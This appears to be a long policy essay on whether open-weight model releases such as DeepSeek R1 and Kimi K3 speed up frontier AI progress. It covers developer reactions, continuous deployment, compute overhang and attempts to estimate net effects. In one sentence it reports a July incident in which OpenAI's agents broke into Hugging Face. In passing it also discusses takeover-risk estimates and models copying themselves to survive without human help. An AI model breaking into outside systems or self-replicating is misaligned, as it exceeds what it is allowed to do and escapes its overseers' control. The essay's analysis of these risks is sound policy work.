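On 27 January 2025, the day Nvidia's shares crashed, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised R1 on X and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Few leading developers have said so plainly that a competitor's open model changed their schedule. OpenAI launched o3-mini, a small reasoning model, four days later, but Altman had already said on 17 January, before R1's release, that it would arrive in about two weeks.

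OpenAI may have hurried other products, such as the deep research tool it launched on 2 February, but there is no previously announced date to compare that launch with. Launching a finished model early gets it to customers sooner and brings the developer their money and feedback sooner, but it doesn't mean the model was trained any earlier.

R1 more clearly influenced what OpenAI was willing to publish. On 31 January, Altman wrote that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, but that changing this wasn't its highest priority. He also expected OpenAI to have a smaller lead than in previous years, which is what Bostrom meant by a closer race. In March, Altman announced plans for an open-weight model. OpenAI postponed it twice, the second time for more safety tests, and released it as gpt-oss on 5 August. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a stronger closed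 model. gpt-oss therefore gave people another good open model without advancing the frontier, and the delays suggest that OpenAI wasn't rushing to match DeepSeek.

Chinese developers seem to have reacted faster. Alibaba launched Qwen2.5-Max on 29 January, the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most of China was on holiday. In February Baidu, which had long defended closed models, promised to open its next Ernie model. The same month, Reuters reported that DeepSeek wanted to launch R1's successor, R2, before its planned date in May, but R2 did not appear that spring.

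Rivalry can make open developers hurry like this even if they would all prefer to go more slowly. A company known for the best open model loses that reputation when another publishes a better one, so it has a reason to release its next model sooner. But these companies were behind the frontier, so their hurrying didn't necessarily advance it, and R1 might have worried them just as much if its weights had not been released.

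Launch counts are a poor measure of whether developers are moving faster. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* cites Nikkei's count of 16 models from ten Chinese companies in September 2026, and puts American launches that month at 10 to 12 or more. The American figure includes variants and updates, and we can't tell from either figure when the developers had originally planned to launch.

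### Kimi K3 and the open-weights letter

Soon after Kimi K3's launch on 16 July 2026, reports emerged that some US officials wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of companies and investors published a letter opposing restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). Its first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and Hugging Face. The signatories asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, investment in shared datasets and tools, and no "premature restrictions on open models". They also defended distillation as a normal technique, but accepted that companies have a legitimate complaint when someone unlawfully extracts value from a closed model.

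The list of signatories grew to 235, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, which left Anthropic as the only frontier developer that had declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Artzi says closed developers oppose open models because these models threaten their valuations, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI signed.

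The letter's signatories claimed that competition from open weights spurs innovation, but they mostly argued for wider use of AI. They wrote that America's leadership depends on AI reaching every sector rather than on a single frontier model. None of them promised in the letter to train a better model or launch one sooner, so the letter is evidence of what they wanted from the government, not of faster development.

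Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post on 27 July. He said he had never wanted to ban open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. He thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. The next day, less than two weeks after Kimi K3's launch, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. The launch might have pushed many of them to work faster.

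Leading developers have also tried to hold followers back. According to an article from Fudan University, Bloomberg reported in early April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, according to ChinaTalk, but it expects people to find ways around them. If such defences work, they lengthen the lead without speeding up the leaders' own research.

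### Can the leaders slow down while open models trail them?

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he was also concerned about the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace among democratic countries, and then seeking agreement with others, including China. He wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risks.

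Amodei also wants the United States to stay ahead. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China would "jump ahead" if America slowed itself down "absolutely correct". Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Trump opposed the new proposal on similar grounds, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

Suppose that Chinese developers are seven months behind and keep going at their present speed. If American developers slow to half speed, the gap shrinks by half a month every month and closes after 14 months. In that time the American developers make seven months of normal progress, so they delay the frontier by seven months. If they stopped completely, Chinese developers would catch up after seven months, so the delay would be the same. No matter how American developers spread out the slowdown, they can delay the frontier only by the length of their lead, which is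 less than the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

But Chinese developers might not keep up their speed. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Only the first can be measured now, and the second could be much longer if Chinese developers depend on learning from new American models. Without new ones, they could still study existing American models, but they would have to go beyond them by themselves.

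This is why ChinaTalk concludes that America could slow down without losing its lead more easily than many people assume. Suppose drafting behind American models saves Chinese developers six months. If American companies hold each new model back six months longer for safety testing, Chinese developers must also wait six months longer to learn from it, and the true gap may barely change. The American companies would lose some revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese competitors.

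Limits on computing power might also slow American developers less than they seem to. IFP estimates that 16 times the computing power, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, which implies about three months per doubling. American developers that gave up half of their computing power would lose about three months and still be about four months ahead of Chinese developers. This assumes that the past relationship between computing power and capability continues, and that China doesn't get many more chips.

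Most of these calculations would be the same if Chinese developers kept their weights private. Amodei made a similar point in July, writing that the most dangerous Chinese model might be one trained in secret for the army. The room for an American slowdown depends on how quickly the best follower could overtake, whether or not it publishes its weights. Open weights reduce that room mainly by letting several followers build on the best model among them and by giving customers an alternative when a closed developer delays a launch.

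So far, open models that trail the frontier haven't prevented short pauses. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported a further pause, and Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. All of this happened after Kimi K3's launch. But a developer with a lead of several months can lose a few weeks and stay ahead, as Bostrom's argument implies, so these pauses are weak evidence about whether a developer could stop for a year.

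In November Amodei proposed legislation that would set a speed limit on self-improving AI. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also acknowledged that a company like his own accelerates the field by being ahead. If he is right about that, leading closed developers push one another to move faster whatever open developers do.

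A follower might also respond to a pause by speeding up. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies a two-player model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leader may pause while the follower sprints. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to believe that losing control of AI would be worse than it had thought, but a chip shortage doesn't have the same effect. The Chinese government's own view of the risks is therefore important.

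China has sent mixed signals about open models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that the day after Kimi K3's launch, Xi Jinping called for countries to encourage open source, but in the same speech asked them to keep AI secure and controllable. Chinese state media dismissed Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold China back. On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the controls could cover the weights of models with at least two trillion parameters, such as Kimi K3. Exporters had to start registering affected technologies immediately, before the rules were final.

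China's commerce ministry said that its proposed export controls on AI technology wouldn't apply to technology already in the public domain, and that open-source projects would get automatic licences, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. New open releases may therefore continue with little more than extra paperwork. If the final rules stopped them, developers outside China would have fewer good models to build on. But Chinese companies could keep training at the same speed, so American developers would gain hardly any extra time for a pause.

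## Does putting models into wide use make progress more gradual?

Many people who worry about powerful AI want developers to hold models back. Others want them to release each model as soon as it works, a policy called continuous deployment, so that society meets AI in small steps. Erik Jenner similarly said that open releases might make the arrival of very capable AI more gradual. But more gradual progress can still bring powerful AI sooner.

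### OpenAI's case for early releases

OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023, three months after it released ChatGPT. The company intended to release increasingly powerful systems and learn from their use, because "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". It argued that this would give people time to learn what AI does well and badly, and let governments write rules while the stakes were still fairly low. OpenAI also argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so nobody could plan the whole transition in advance.

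Sam Altman also wrote in his essay, copied to a forum as *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, that many people at OpenAI thought the safest future combined early AGI with slow improvement afterwards. He thought that if AGI came early, there would be less spare computing power to drive a sudden jump, and developers would find it easier to coordinate. Easier coordination was more plausible in 2023, when nearly all the leading developers were American, than in 2026, when Chinese companies were only months behind.

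OpenAI argues that people and institutions adapt to AI that they can use. It also argues that wide use exhausts easy improvements that would otherwise accumulate, so later models improve on earlier ones by smaller amounts. The claim about adaptation doesn't depend on the rest. Universities changed their exams after students began using ChatGPT, and would have had to whether or not unused chips were piling up. And a developer with no spare chips could still make a sudden jump by discovering a much better training method.

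The claim about adaptation is the easiest of these to believe, but adapting to one AI capability doesn't always prepare a society for new ones. A country whose universities have learned to deal with AI-written essays may still have electricity companies that are unprepared for AI hackers.

OpenAI later stopped expecting AGI to arrive in one dramatic breakthrough and now sees it as a continuous process of small improvements, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. That view supports continuous deployment, but the 2023 essay had allowed for a change of plan if releases began to do more harm than good, for example by accelerating an unsafe race. The company's reported decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits that exception.

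The essay mentioned open-sourcing, along with the API, as a way to get more people using AI, but it wasn't mainly an argument for open weights. Altman wrote in a footnote that OpenAI had been wrong to think it should release everything, and that it now wanted to find safe ways to share access.

### Gradual can still be fast

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, defined a gradual or "slow" takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent now, so even a slow takeoff would be very fast by historical standards. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because people can usually build a worse version of a technology before a good one, and a worse version of very powerful AI would already transform the economy. He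 considered nuclear weapons the biggest exception to this pattern.

In the discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a participant, apparently Christiano, gave an example of how little warning there might be before a slow takeoff. Suppose AI can replace human workers perfectly, human output stays at about 1 and AI output triples every year. Over four years, AI output grows from about 0.01 to 1, so total output roughly doubles, from 1.01 to 2. A year later, AI output is 3 and total output has doubled again to 4. This just about counts as a slow takeoff, yet AI made up only 1 per cent of the economy at the start. The participant had raised their estimate of the probability of a fast takeoff from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent.

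The researcher Tom Davidson also expected change to be continuous but quick. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* reports his prediction that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

### Two worlds with the same final date

Suppose AI can do all office tasks by January 2031. In one scenario, developers release a better model every January from 2027, and each can do another 20 per cent of the tasks. In the other, they release nothing until 2031. Schools, companies and governments can prepare for 20 per cent of the tasks each year, but only for tasks they have already seen AI do.

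| January | Yearly releases: tasks AI can do | Yearly releases: tasks society isn't ready for | Single release: tasks AI can do | Single release: tasks society isn't ready for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 2029 | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 2031 | 100% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 2033 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| 2036 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Both worlds reach full capability in the same month, but the world with yearly releases is much better prepared. The developer in the single-release world might have built the same yearly models in secret. Continuous deployment would then have changed what the public saw, but not how quickly the developer's best model improved.

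The final dates are unlikely to stay the same, though, because a developer that releases products earns money and attracts investors. Suppose the extra money lets developers release a new model every nine months instead of every twelve. AI can then do all office tasks in January 2030, a year sooner. Society has had only three years to prepare by then, so it is unprepared for 40 per cent of the tasks. This is better than facing everything at once, but worse than with yearly releases. Progress is gradual in this version, but the releases make powerful AI arrive earlier.

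One commenter on Altman's essay thought ChatGPT had already done something like this by greatly intensifying the race between developers. They argued that an early date would help coordination only if OpenAI made a serious effort to coordinate, and suspected that Altman might be justifying something he already wanted to do. His argument could be right whatever his motives. But given the investment that followed ChatGPT and the tens of billions of dollars that leading closed developers now earn each year, it is hard to believe that wide use left the date unchanged.

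### What builds up when nobody uses it?

An overhang is the potential that accumulates during a delay. A hardware overhang builds up if developers stop large training runs while chips keep getting better and cheaper. When the developers resume, they can use much more computing power and may skip several steps.

Investment can have the same effect. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) considered a case where companies spend billions of dollars on larger models but only millions on agents. If agents turned out to matter, a small extra investment could improve AI suddenly. He called this neglected potential "dry tinder". Investing in agents early would use up some of the easy improvements and leave fewer for later.

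An elicitation overhang exists when a model can do more than its users have managed to get out of it. Christiano's example is chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Several people discovered the technique independently within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020, but it didn't spread widely then. Christiano attributes this to both limited access to GPT-3 and the technique's poor results on the models of the time. Wider access might therefore have led people to use some of this untapped ability sooner, though the technique would still have needed better models to be very useful.

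He guessed that if better agents brought AI progress forward by one day in 2023, slower progress later would cancel about half a day of that gain, though he thought anything from 0 to 0.9 days was reasonable. On his central guess, powerful AI would still arrive half a day sooner.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much more useful time will be when AI is very capable. Let r be the number of days that come back later for each day lost now, and v the value of a later day compared with a day now. The trade breaks even when

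rv = 1.

Christiano guessed that a day of safety research would be worth at least twice as much once AI is very powerful, because researchers could study dangerous behaviour directly. With r = 0.5 and v = 2, the gain cancels the loss. With r = 0.9 the gain is clearly larger than the loss, and with r = 0 there is no gain. He was therefore ambivalent about the overall effect, but he liked agents because they work through steps that people can read, which he thought made them safer than one large model with the same abilities. Even so, he advised against speeding up agents as a way to improve safety.

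His guess applies less well to open releases in 2026. Companies now spend heavily on agents, so fewer neglected improvements remain. He also made an exception for computing power, because producing more or better chips speeds up later progress too. If open releases lead chipmakers to build more factories, perhaps through the growth in hosting, little of the lost time would be regained later. OpenAI's Stargate plan is hard to reconcile with Altman's concern about spare computing power, although chips that a developer uses immediately are not spare.

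Some people believed the opposite, that faster progress now builds momentum and speeds up later progress. Christiano knew of this view but thought the previous ten years of AI were evidence against it. Spending on chips has grown enormously since he wrote, though, so there is little sign yet of the slowdown he expected early investment to cause.

### How much of a delay do developers make up?

Critics of the overhang argument say that its supporters exaggerate how quickly AI would catch up after a delay. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, from a research group that studies the future of AI, compares two simple possibilities. After a pause, developers might return to where they would have been without it, or they might continue from where they stopped at their old speed. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between. If c is the share of a pause that developers make up, a pause of length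 t delays powerful AI by

(1 − c)t.

A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* argued that a pause followed by partial catch-up would delay powerful AI but shorten the critical period just before it. Suppose powerful AI is four years away and the last two years are critical. Developers pause for two years and later make up half of the delay, so they fit four years of progress into the three years after the pause and reach powerful AI after five years. If they progress at a constant rate after the pause, the critical period shrinks from 24 months to 18. Society gains 18 months before the critical period but loses 6 months of it, so the pause is worthwhile unless a critical month is worth more than three ordinary ones.

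A pause delays AI directly and creates an overhang only as a side effect. Side effects are sometimes larger than direct effects, but *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that people who believe this about overhang need to show why. A commenter replied that after a three-year pause, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power, and that hobbyists would also have improved the software.

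The 64-fold figure looks too high. The commenter supported it by saying that one Nvidia graphics card, the 4090, was four times better at running models than an earlier one, the 3090. Those cards came out about two years apart, so the same rate would give an eightfold improvement in three years, which is still a large increase.

History offers few examples of overhang. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, the short answer is no. The discussion of that article mentions land speed records as a partial case, but the catch-up didn't last and few people were working on the technology. The US navy between the world wars might be another, though other great powers' navies showed nothing similar.

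A reader objected that AI may differ from most technologies. Research is the main obstacle in most of them, so a pause in research leaves nothing to catch up with, but in AI the obstacle might be computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. This is a good objection if developers could train a much larger model without learning from the intermediate ones. AI Impacts suggests asking how much worse than GPT-4 a model of the same size would have been if trained in 2018. If it would have been nearly as good, computing power was the main obstacle and a large overhang is possible. If it would have been much worse, developers needed the research of the intervening years.

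Large jumps are rare whether or not developers release models continuously. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. The group found that large jumps are extremely rare across all technologies and wasn't convinced that AI would be different, though it considered the question open. If large jumps are unlikely anyway, releasing models continuously prevents fewer of them than its supporters suggest. It also doesn't prevent all of them. After more than three years of continual model releases, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded.

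### What do open weights add to closed products?

All these arguments also apply to closed products, which hundreds of millions of people already use. If developers stopped publishing weights, OpenAI and Anthropic would still sell access to newer models and keep using their chips. Ending open releases would therefore create much less overhang than pausing training. Open weights can make AI's arrival more gradual mainly by reaching people who can't or won't use closed models, and by letting outsiders adapt models in ways an API doesn't allow.

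OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses the word "overhang" for the gap between what AI can do and the value that most people and countries get from it, which wider access could reduce. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, George Osborne (2026) warned that countries which use AI less could fall behind in ways that are hard to reverse. Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs OpenAI's programme for governments, so he also has a commercial interest in selling them more AI.

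OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* reports that workers who use more advanced features save more time. But heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* points out that OpenAI can't see how much a country uses other companies' models, and that its figures don't show that AI use causes economic gains. Closing the gap between what models can do and how people use them would do little to prevent a sudden jump at the frontier. A factory that starts using an existing model will feel the effects of AI sooner, but developers will still have the chips and ideas that could produce a better one.

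Open models can reach some of these people because they are usually several times cheaper than closed ones. A hospital can run one on its own computers and keep patients' records there, and a mining company can use one where it has no internet connection. CSET notes that organisations with unusual data can fine-tune an open model for their own purposes without the developer's permission. People in Russia and Iran, where OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell access, can still download models from Alibaba or DeepSeek.

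People who download an open model still need computers to run it. A model with two trillion weights, roughly the size at which China's proposed export controls begin, takes up 2,000 gigabytes at one byte per weight. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a company would need 25 of them just to store the model in memory. A small open model runs on a laptop but can do much less. People who rent a large open model from a hosting company avoid this expense, but they again depend on an outside supplier and an internet connection.

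### How many people use open models?

Meta said in March 2025 that people had downloaded its Llama models a billion times. That isn't a count of users, because one company's servers may download the same model thousands of times and many people never use what they download. Xu and colleagues cite an August 2026 Hugging Face report of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Someone has at least changed each of these, though often only by compressing it to fit on a smaller computer. The report covers models published on the site, so it doesn't show how many of them businesses use.

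Business use of open models seems to have risen late but quickly. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in mid-2025 that these models handled 13 per cent of companies' AI work, down from 19 per cent six months earlier. The sharp rises at AT&T and on Databricks came in 2026. These figures come from different groups of customers, so they don't form a single trend.

They also don't show how many people were new to AI. When AT&T moves work from a closed model to an open one, it saves money, but its staff have already adapted to AI. The first-time users who matter most to the argument, such as a school that can't afford an API or a clinic without reliable internet, are the hardest to count, because nobody else can see a model running on a private computer.

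### A published model can't be recalled

Continuous deployment depends on developers being able to correct their mistakes. In its 2023 essay, OpenAI called for a "tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. Everyone who used the model through ChatGPT got the earlier version back automatically.

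Moonshot couldn't do this with Kimi K3. It could publish a corrected version, but people who preferred the old one would keep their copies. The developer also learns less about misuse, since it can't see what people do on their own machines. Researchers can study the modified versions that people publish, but criminals have little reason to publish theirs.

*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that OpenAI tried to learn about misuse before releasing gpt-oss by fine-tuning the model to perform harmful tasks. The company concluded that it wasn't substantially more dangerous than models people could already use. Outsiders have since published hundreds of versions without its safeguards. DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks but didn't publish comparable tests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call each new release "another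 uncontrolled experiment on the public".

Small steps still offer some protection. If each open model is only slightly more capable than the last, one bad release does limited extra harm, and the developer can decide not to publish the next one. Leading open models also trail closed ones by several months. That gives people time to prepare for a capability they have already seen in a closed model, for example by fixing software flaws before anyone can download a model that is good at exploiting them. Özcan and colleagues want precautions of this kind, including better security for power grids and stricter checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

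But this protection depends on noticing harm quickly. Suppose people take a year to discover that an open model helps criminals make a weapon, while developers publish a better model every four months. By the time they find out, two newer models are public and a third is due. Jenner wanted developers to say in advance when they would stop publishing weights, because he thought it would be infeasible to apply most protections against an AI takeover consistently if people were running copies without safeguards.

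## Has anyone worked out the net effect?

No published estimate of the net effect of open releases on frontier progress has turned up. Open releases attract some money, reduce some profits, help some researchers and speed up some rivals. Estimating the net effect would require converting all of this to one unit, such as days gained or lost, and adding it up. Ben Cottier's figure of half a month is probably the closest, but he was estimating how soon people would get better results on particular tasks from models like GPT-3. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) mathematically compares four ways of releasing a model, but the comparison begins after the developer has finished the model, so it can't show whether the next one arrives sooner.

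### What an estimate would need

An estimate needs the change that open releases cause in frontier developers' spending on computing, the change in how efficiently they do research, and how long each change lasts. Spending is the easiest to convert into time, because the computing used for training has grown at a fairly steady rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth at 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020. If training compute grows by a factor g each year, a lasting change that multiplies it by k brings every later level forward by

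ln k / ln g years.

For a 10 per cent rise, the gain is 0.095/1.609 = 0.059 years, or about 22 days. Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent range of 4x to 6x for the growth rate, which would put the gain between 19 and 25 days.

| Change in frontier training compute | How long it lasts | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more than otherwise | Permanently | Each level arrives about 22 days sooner |
| 10% less than otherwise | Permanently | Each level arrives about 24 days later |
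| 10% more than otherwise | One year | About 22 days sooner during that year, then no difference |
| Growth of 5.5x a year instead of 5x | Until compute has grown 125-fold | That level arrives about two months sooner |

Open releases would have to make frontier training runs five times as large as they would otherwise have been to bring a given level of AI capability forward by a year through compute alone. That is very implausible, since open releases mostly trail the frontier. Even doubling all frontier training compute would gain only about five months, less than the six months a developer would gain by cancelling the safety pause in Bostrom's example.

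Investment in open developers looks small by this measure. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. The $2 billion invested in Reflection AI is 0.2 per cent of that. If that money raised frontier training compute by the same percentage, the gain would be less than half a day.

Demand for hosting open models might not raise frontier training compute at all, since companies other than the frontier developers probably own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI expects that the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years, after which their compute could grow only about as fast as total chip production. If hosting demand leads to more chip factories, those factories would then matter more to the frontier than they do now.

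Compute is also only one input to capability. Developers keep finding better training methods, so they get more from the same chips. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods make each unit of compute three times as useful every year. Effective compute then grows 15x a year, and a lasting 10 per cent rise in chips is worth only 13 days of progress.

Effects on research can also outweigh effects on spending, depending on how long they last. Suppose lost profits permanently cut frontier compute by 5 per cent, while outsiders' work makes training methods improve 2 per cent faster. After T years, the frontier is ahead of where it would have been by roughly

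(0.02 × T × ln 3 + ln 0.95) / ln 15 years.

It is a day behind after two years and eight days ahead after five. The percentages are invented, but they show how someone could know the size of both effects and still get the direction wrong. If early progress also uses up an overhang, as Christiano supposed, some of the gain would disappear later.

### Did the frontier speed up after major open releases?

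If open releases had a large effect, it might show up in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the highest score on the index began to rise faster. The researchers took the 17 record scores set between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. They tried 5,000 possible dates for the breakpoint, and 8 April 2024 fitted best. The highest score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards.

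The date of the break is too uncertain to be good evidence of its cause. The estimate falls ten days before Meta released Llama 3, but the 90 per cent range runs from March 2023 to August 2024. That range begins two weeks after the weights of the first LLaMA leaked, and includes the releases of Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral's Mixtral models. It also includes the release of GPT-4o and much of the investment that followed ChatGPT, so the timing fits almost any explanation.

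Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, fit best across those three. Epoch AI connects the acceleration with reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning tasks on which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

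Even these researchers couldn't isolate a cause, because within a few months developers had begun to use more computing for each answer, rely more on reinforcement learning and train models to write out their reasoning. And OpenAI didn't publish the weights of the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini.

DeepSeek released R1 five months after the end of the range, so R1 can't explain this break. There is no obvious second break either. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year. From o1 in December 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose from 142.7 to 162.5, or about 13 points a year. This steady rise is some evidence against a dramatic effect from R1. But only two of the record-setting reasoning models came before R1, so there is hardly any earlier trend to compare it with.

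The index is probably too imprecise to detect an effect of realistic size. At 14 points a year, a gain of 22 days adds only 0.8 points, while the 90 per cent range for Claude Fable 5 alone runs from 159.3 to 165.8, or more than five months of progress.

### Why before-and-after comparisons can't settle it

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, by the economist Daniel Björkegren, comes closer than the index to measuring an effect of openness itself. It uses interest rates on US government bonds to compare 23 open releases with 24 closed ones from late 2022 to 2025. In theory, people who expect AI to make them very rich, or to kill them, have less reason to save for the distant future, so they would demand a higher return before lending money for 30 years.

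Björkegren measured how yields moved from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after, relative to their usual trend. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. The difference was statistically clear, although in some tests the rise around open releases was hard to tell apart from the trend. He found no similar difference when he divided the models by performance, distance from the frontier or, among the open ones, whether the developer was Chinese.

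Investors might therefore think open releases make extreme outcomes more likely. But Björkegren also suggests that open models could lead many more companies to borrow for their own AI projects, which would raise interest rates without changing when powerful AI arrives. He also looked at forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus for when someone would announce the first general AI system. These forecasts moved in much the same way around open and closed releases, so they are not evidence that forecasters thought open weights had a special effect on timelines.

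All of this depends on release dates being unrelated to anything else that moves interest rates. With 47 releases in under three years, many of the 30-day windows also overlap. Björkegren adjusted for the overlap, but he still had to assume that the effects of separate releases add together.

A better study of the same kind would still struggle to measure effects that take years to appear. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so if R1 had persuaded a company to begin one in January 2025, the company couldn't have trained a model there until about January 2027. Dozens of other releases would have followed R1 by then, so nobody could attribute the model to R1 from the dates alone.

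The timing can also mislead in the other direction. Open developers often follow a closed advance, as DeepSeek did with R1, so progress would be fast around the time of open releases even if those releases had no effect on it.

Researchers usually deal with such problems by finding a comparison group. Habibi could compare language-model researchers with programmers who worked on other things, because LLaMA's release mattered much less to those programmers. There is no such group for measuring how DeepSeek's R1 affected frontier AI development, because every leading developer could download it on the same day and every investor read the same news.

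### EleutherAI's case for publishing

Developers have had to decide without an estimate whether to publish their models. In 2021 EleutherAI, which was building an open model similar to GPT-3, argued that releasing it would benefit society on balance. The group thought more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 had happened when OpenAI published its paper, because the paper showed how simple such a model was to build. Well-funded organisations could copy GPT-3, and several were already doing so. EleutherAI also believed that some important safety research needed the weights of large models, which researchers without much money couldn't build themselves.

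EleutherAI didn't calculate the 99 per cent figure, which is best understood as "nearly all". Its reasoning fits Cottier's finding that the leading developers had little use for other people's weights, but applies less well to a model that others couldn't soon copy. EleutherAI accepted a limit of this kind, writing that it wouldn't release a model with a quadrillion parameters because nobody could know what such a system might do.

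Connor Leahy, one of the group's founders, later became more cautious about publishing. In 2022 he helped found Conjecture, an AI safety company that keeps its research private by default and decides case by case whether to release a model. The company still defended EleutherAI's releases, saying they would help safety research more than they would do harm by speeding up AI progress. It accepted that they might speed up progress, but didn't estimate by how much.

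Someone who had interviewed Leahy at length tried to quantify the good and harm EleutherAI had done, using the harm from publishing the GPT-3 paper as the unit. The net estimate ranged from −1 to about +3.3, so the interviewer thought the group had plausibly done more good than harm. But most of the estimated benefit came from EleutherAI's influence on people, including several core members who moved into safety research.

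The interviewer gave a range of −0.4 to +0.2 for publishing GPT-J, one of EleutherAI's open models. The range for publishing the Pile, the group's collection of training text, was −0.4 to −0.1, because leading developers used it to train their own models. The numbers are guesses, and the interviewer admitted that ranges can't properly be added this way. Still, they illustrate how someone can approve of an organisation that publishes weights while being unsure whether publishing them did any good.

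### Deaths now against risks later

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, considered a more dangerous case in June 2025, asking whether developers should publish models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He guessed that such releases would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly by slightly raising the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. He put that extra chance at somewhat more than 0.1 per cent a year and COVID's death toll at about 30 million. An extra chance of exactly 0.1 per cent would give 30,000 deaths a year, so his total requires a chance of about 0.3 per cent or some deadlier outbreaks.

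Greenblatt nevertheless thought the benefits were probably larger. Open weights would help safety researchers outside AI companies and make the public more aware of what AI can do. Both could reduce the risk of AI takeover, which he put at roughly 30 per cent. Averaging across possible outcomes, he expected AI to kill perhaps 20 per cent of people, through takeover or other causes.

Twenty per cent of a world population of 8 billion is 1.6 billion people. Five years of releases at 100,000 deaths a year would kill 500,000 people. On Greenblatt's figures, the releases would be worthwhile if they reduced the later deaths by just one part in 3,200. But if they sped up AI and raised the later risk by the same proportion, the benefit would disappear. He mentioned that outsiders might use open models to advance AI in general, which he thought was probably bad, and that lost revenue might slow the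 largest companies, which he considered more speculative. He didn't estimate either effect, although on his figures a very small one could reverse his conclusion.

Greenblatt was also unsure of the benefits. A commenter objected that safety researchers had hardly used the full DeepSeek models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. This suggests that developers could provide much of the benefit without publishing their best weights. Greenblatt didn't campaign for releases because they would probably cause deaths, but he thought people worried about AI takeover shouldn't campaign against them either.

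Greenblatt expected his view to change once models could make progress in AI algorithms about 1.5 times faster, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. According to the website Globaia, the evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. This is a second-hand report about a closed developer, and the estimate may not measure the same thing as Greenblatt's threshold. But if it is roughly right, open models could reach the threshold fairly soon, since they trail closed models by months.

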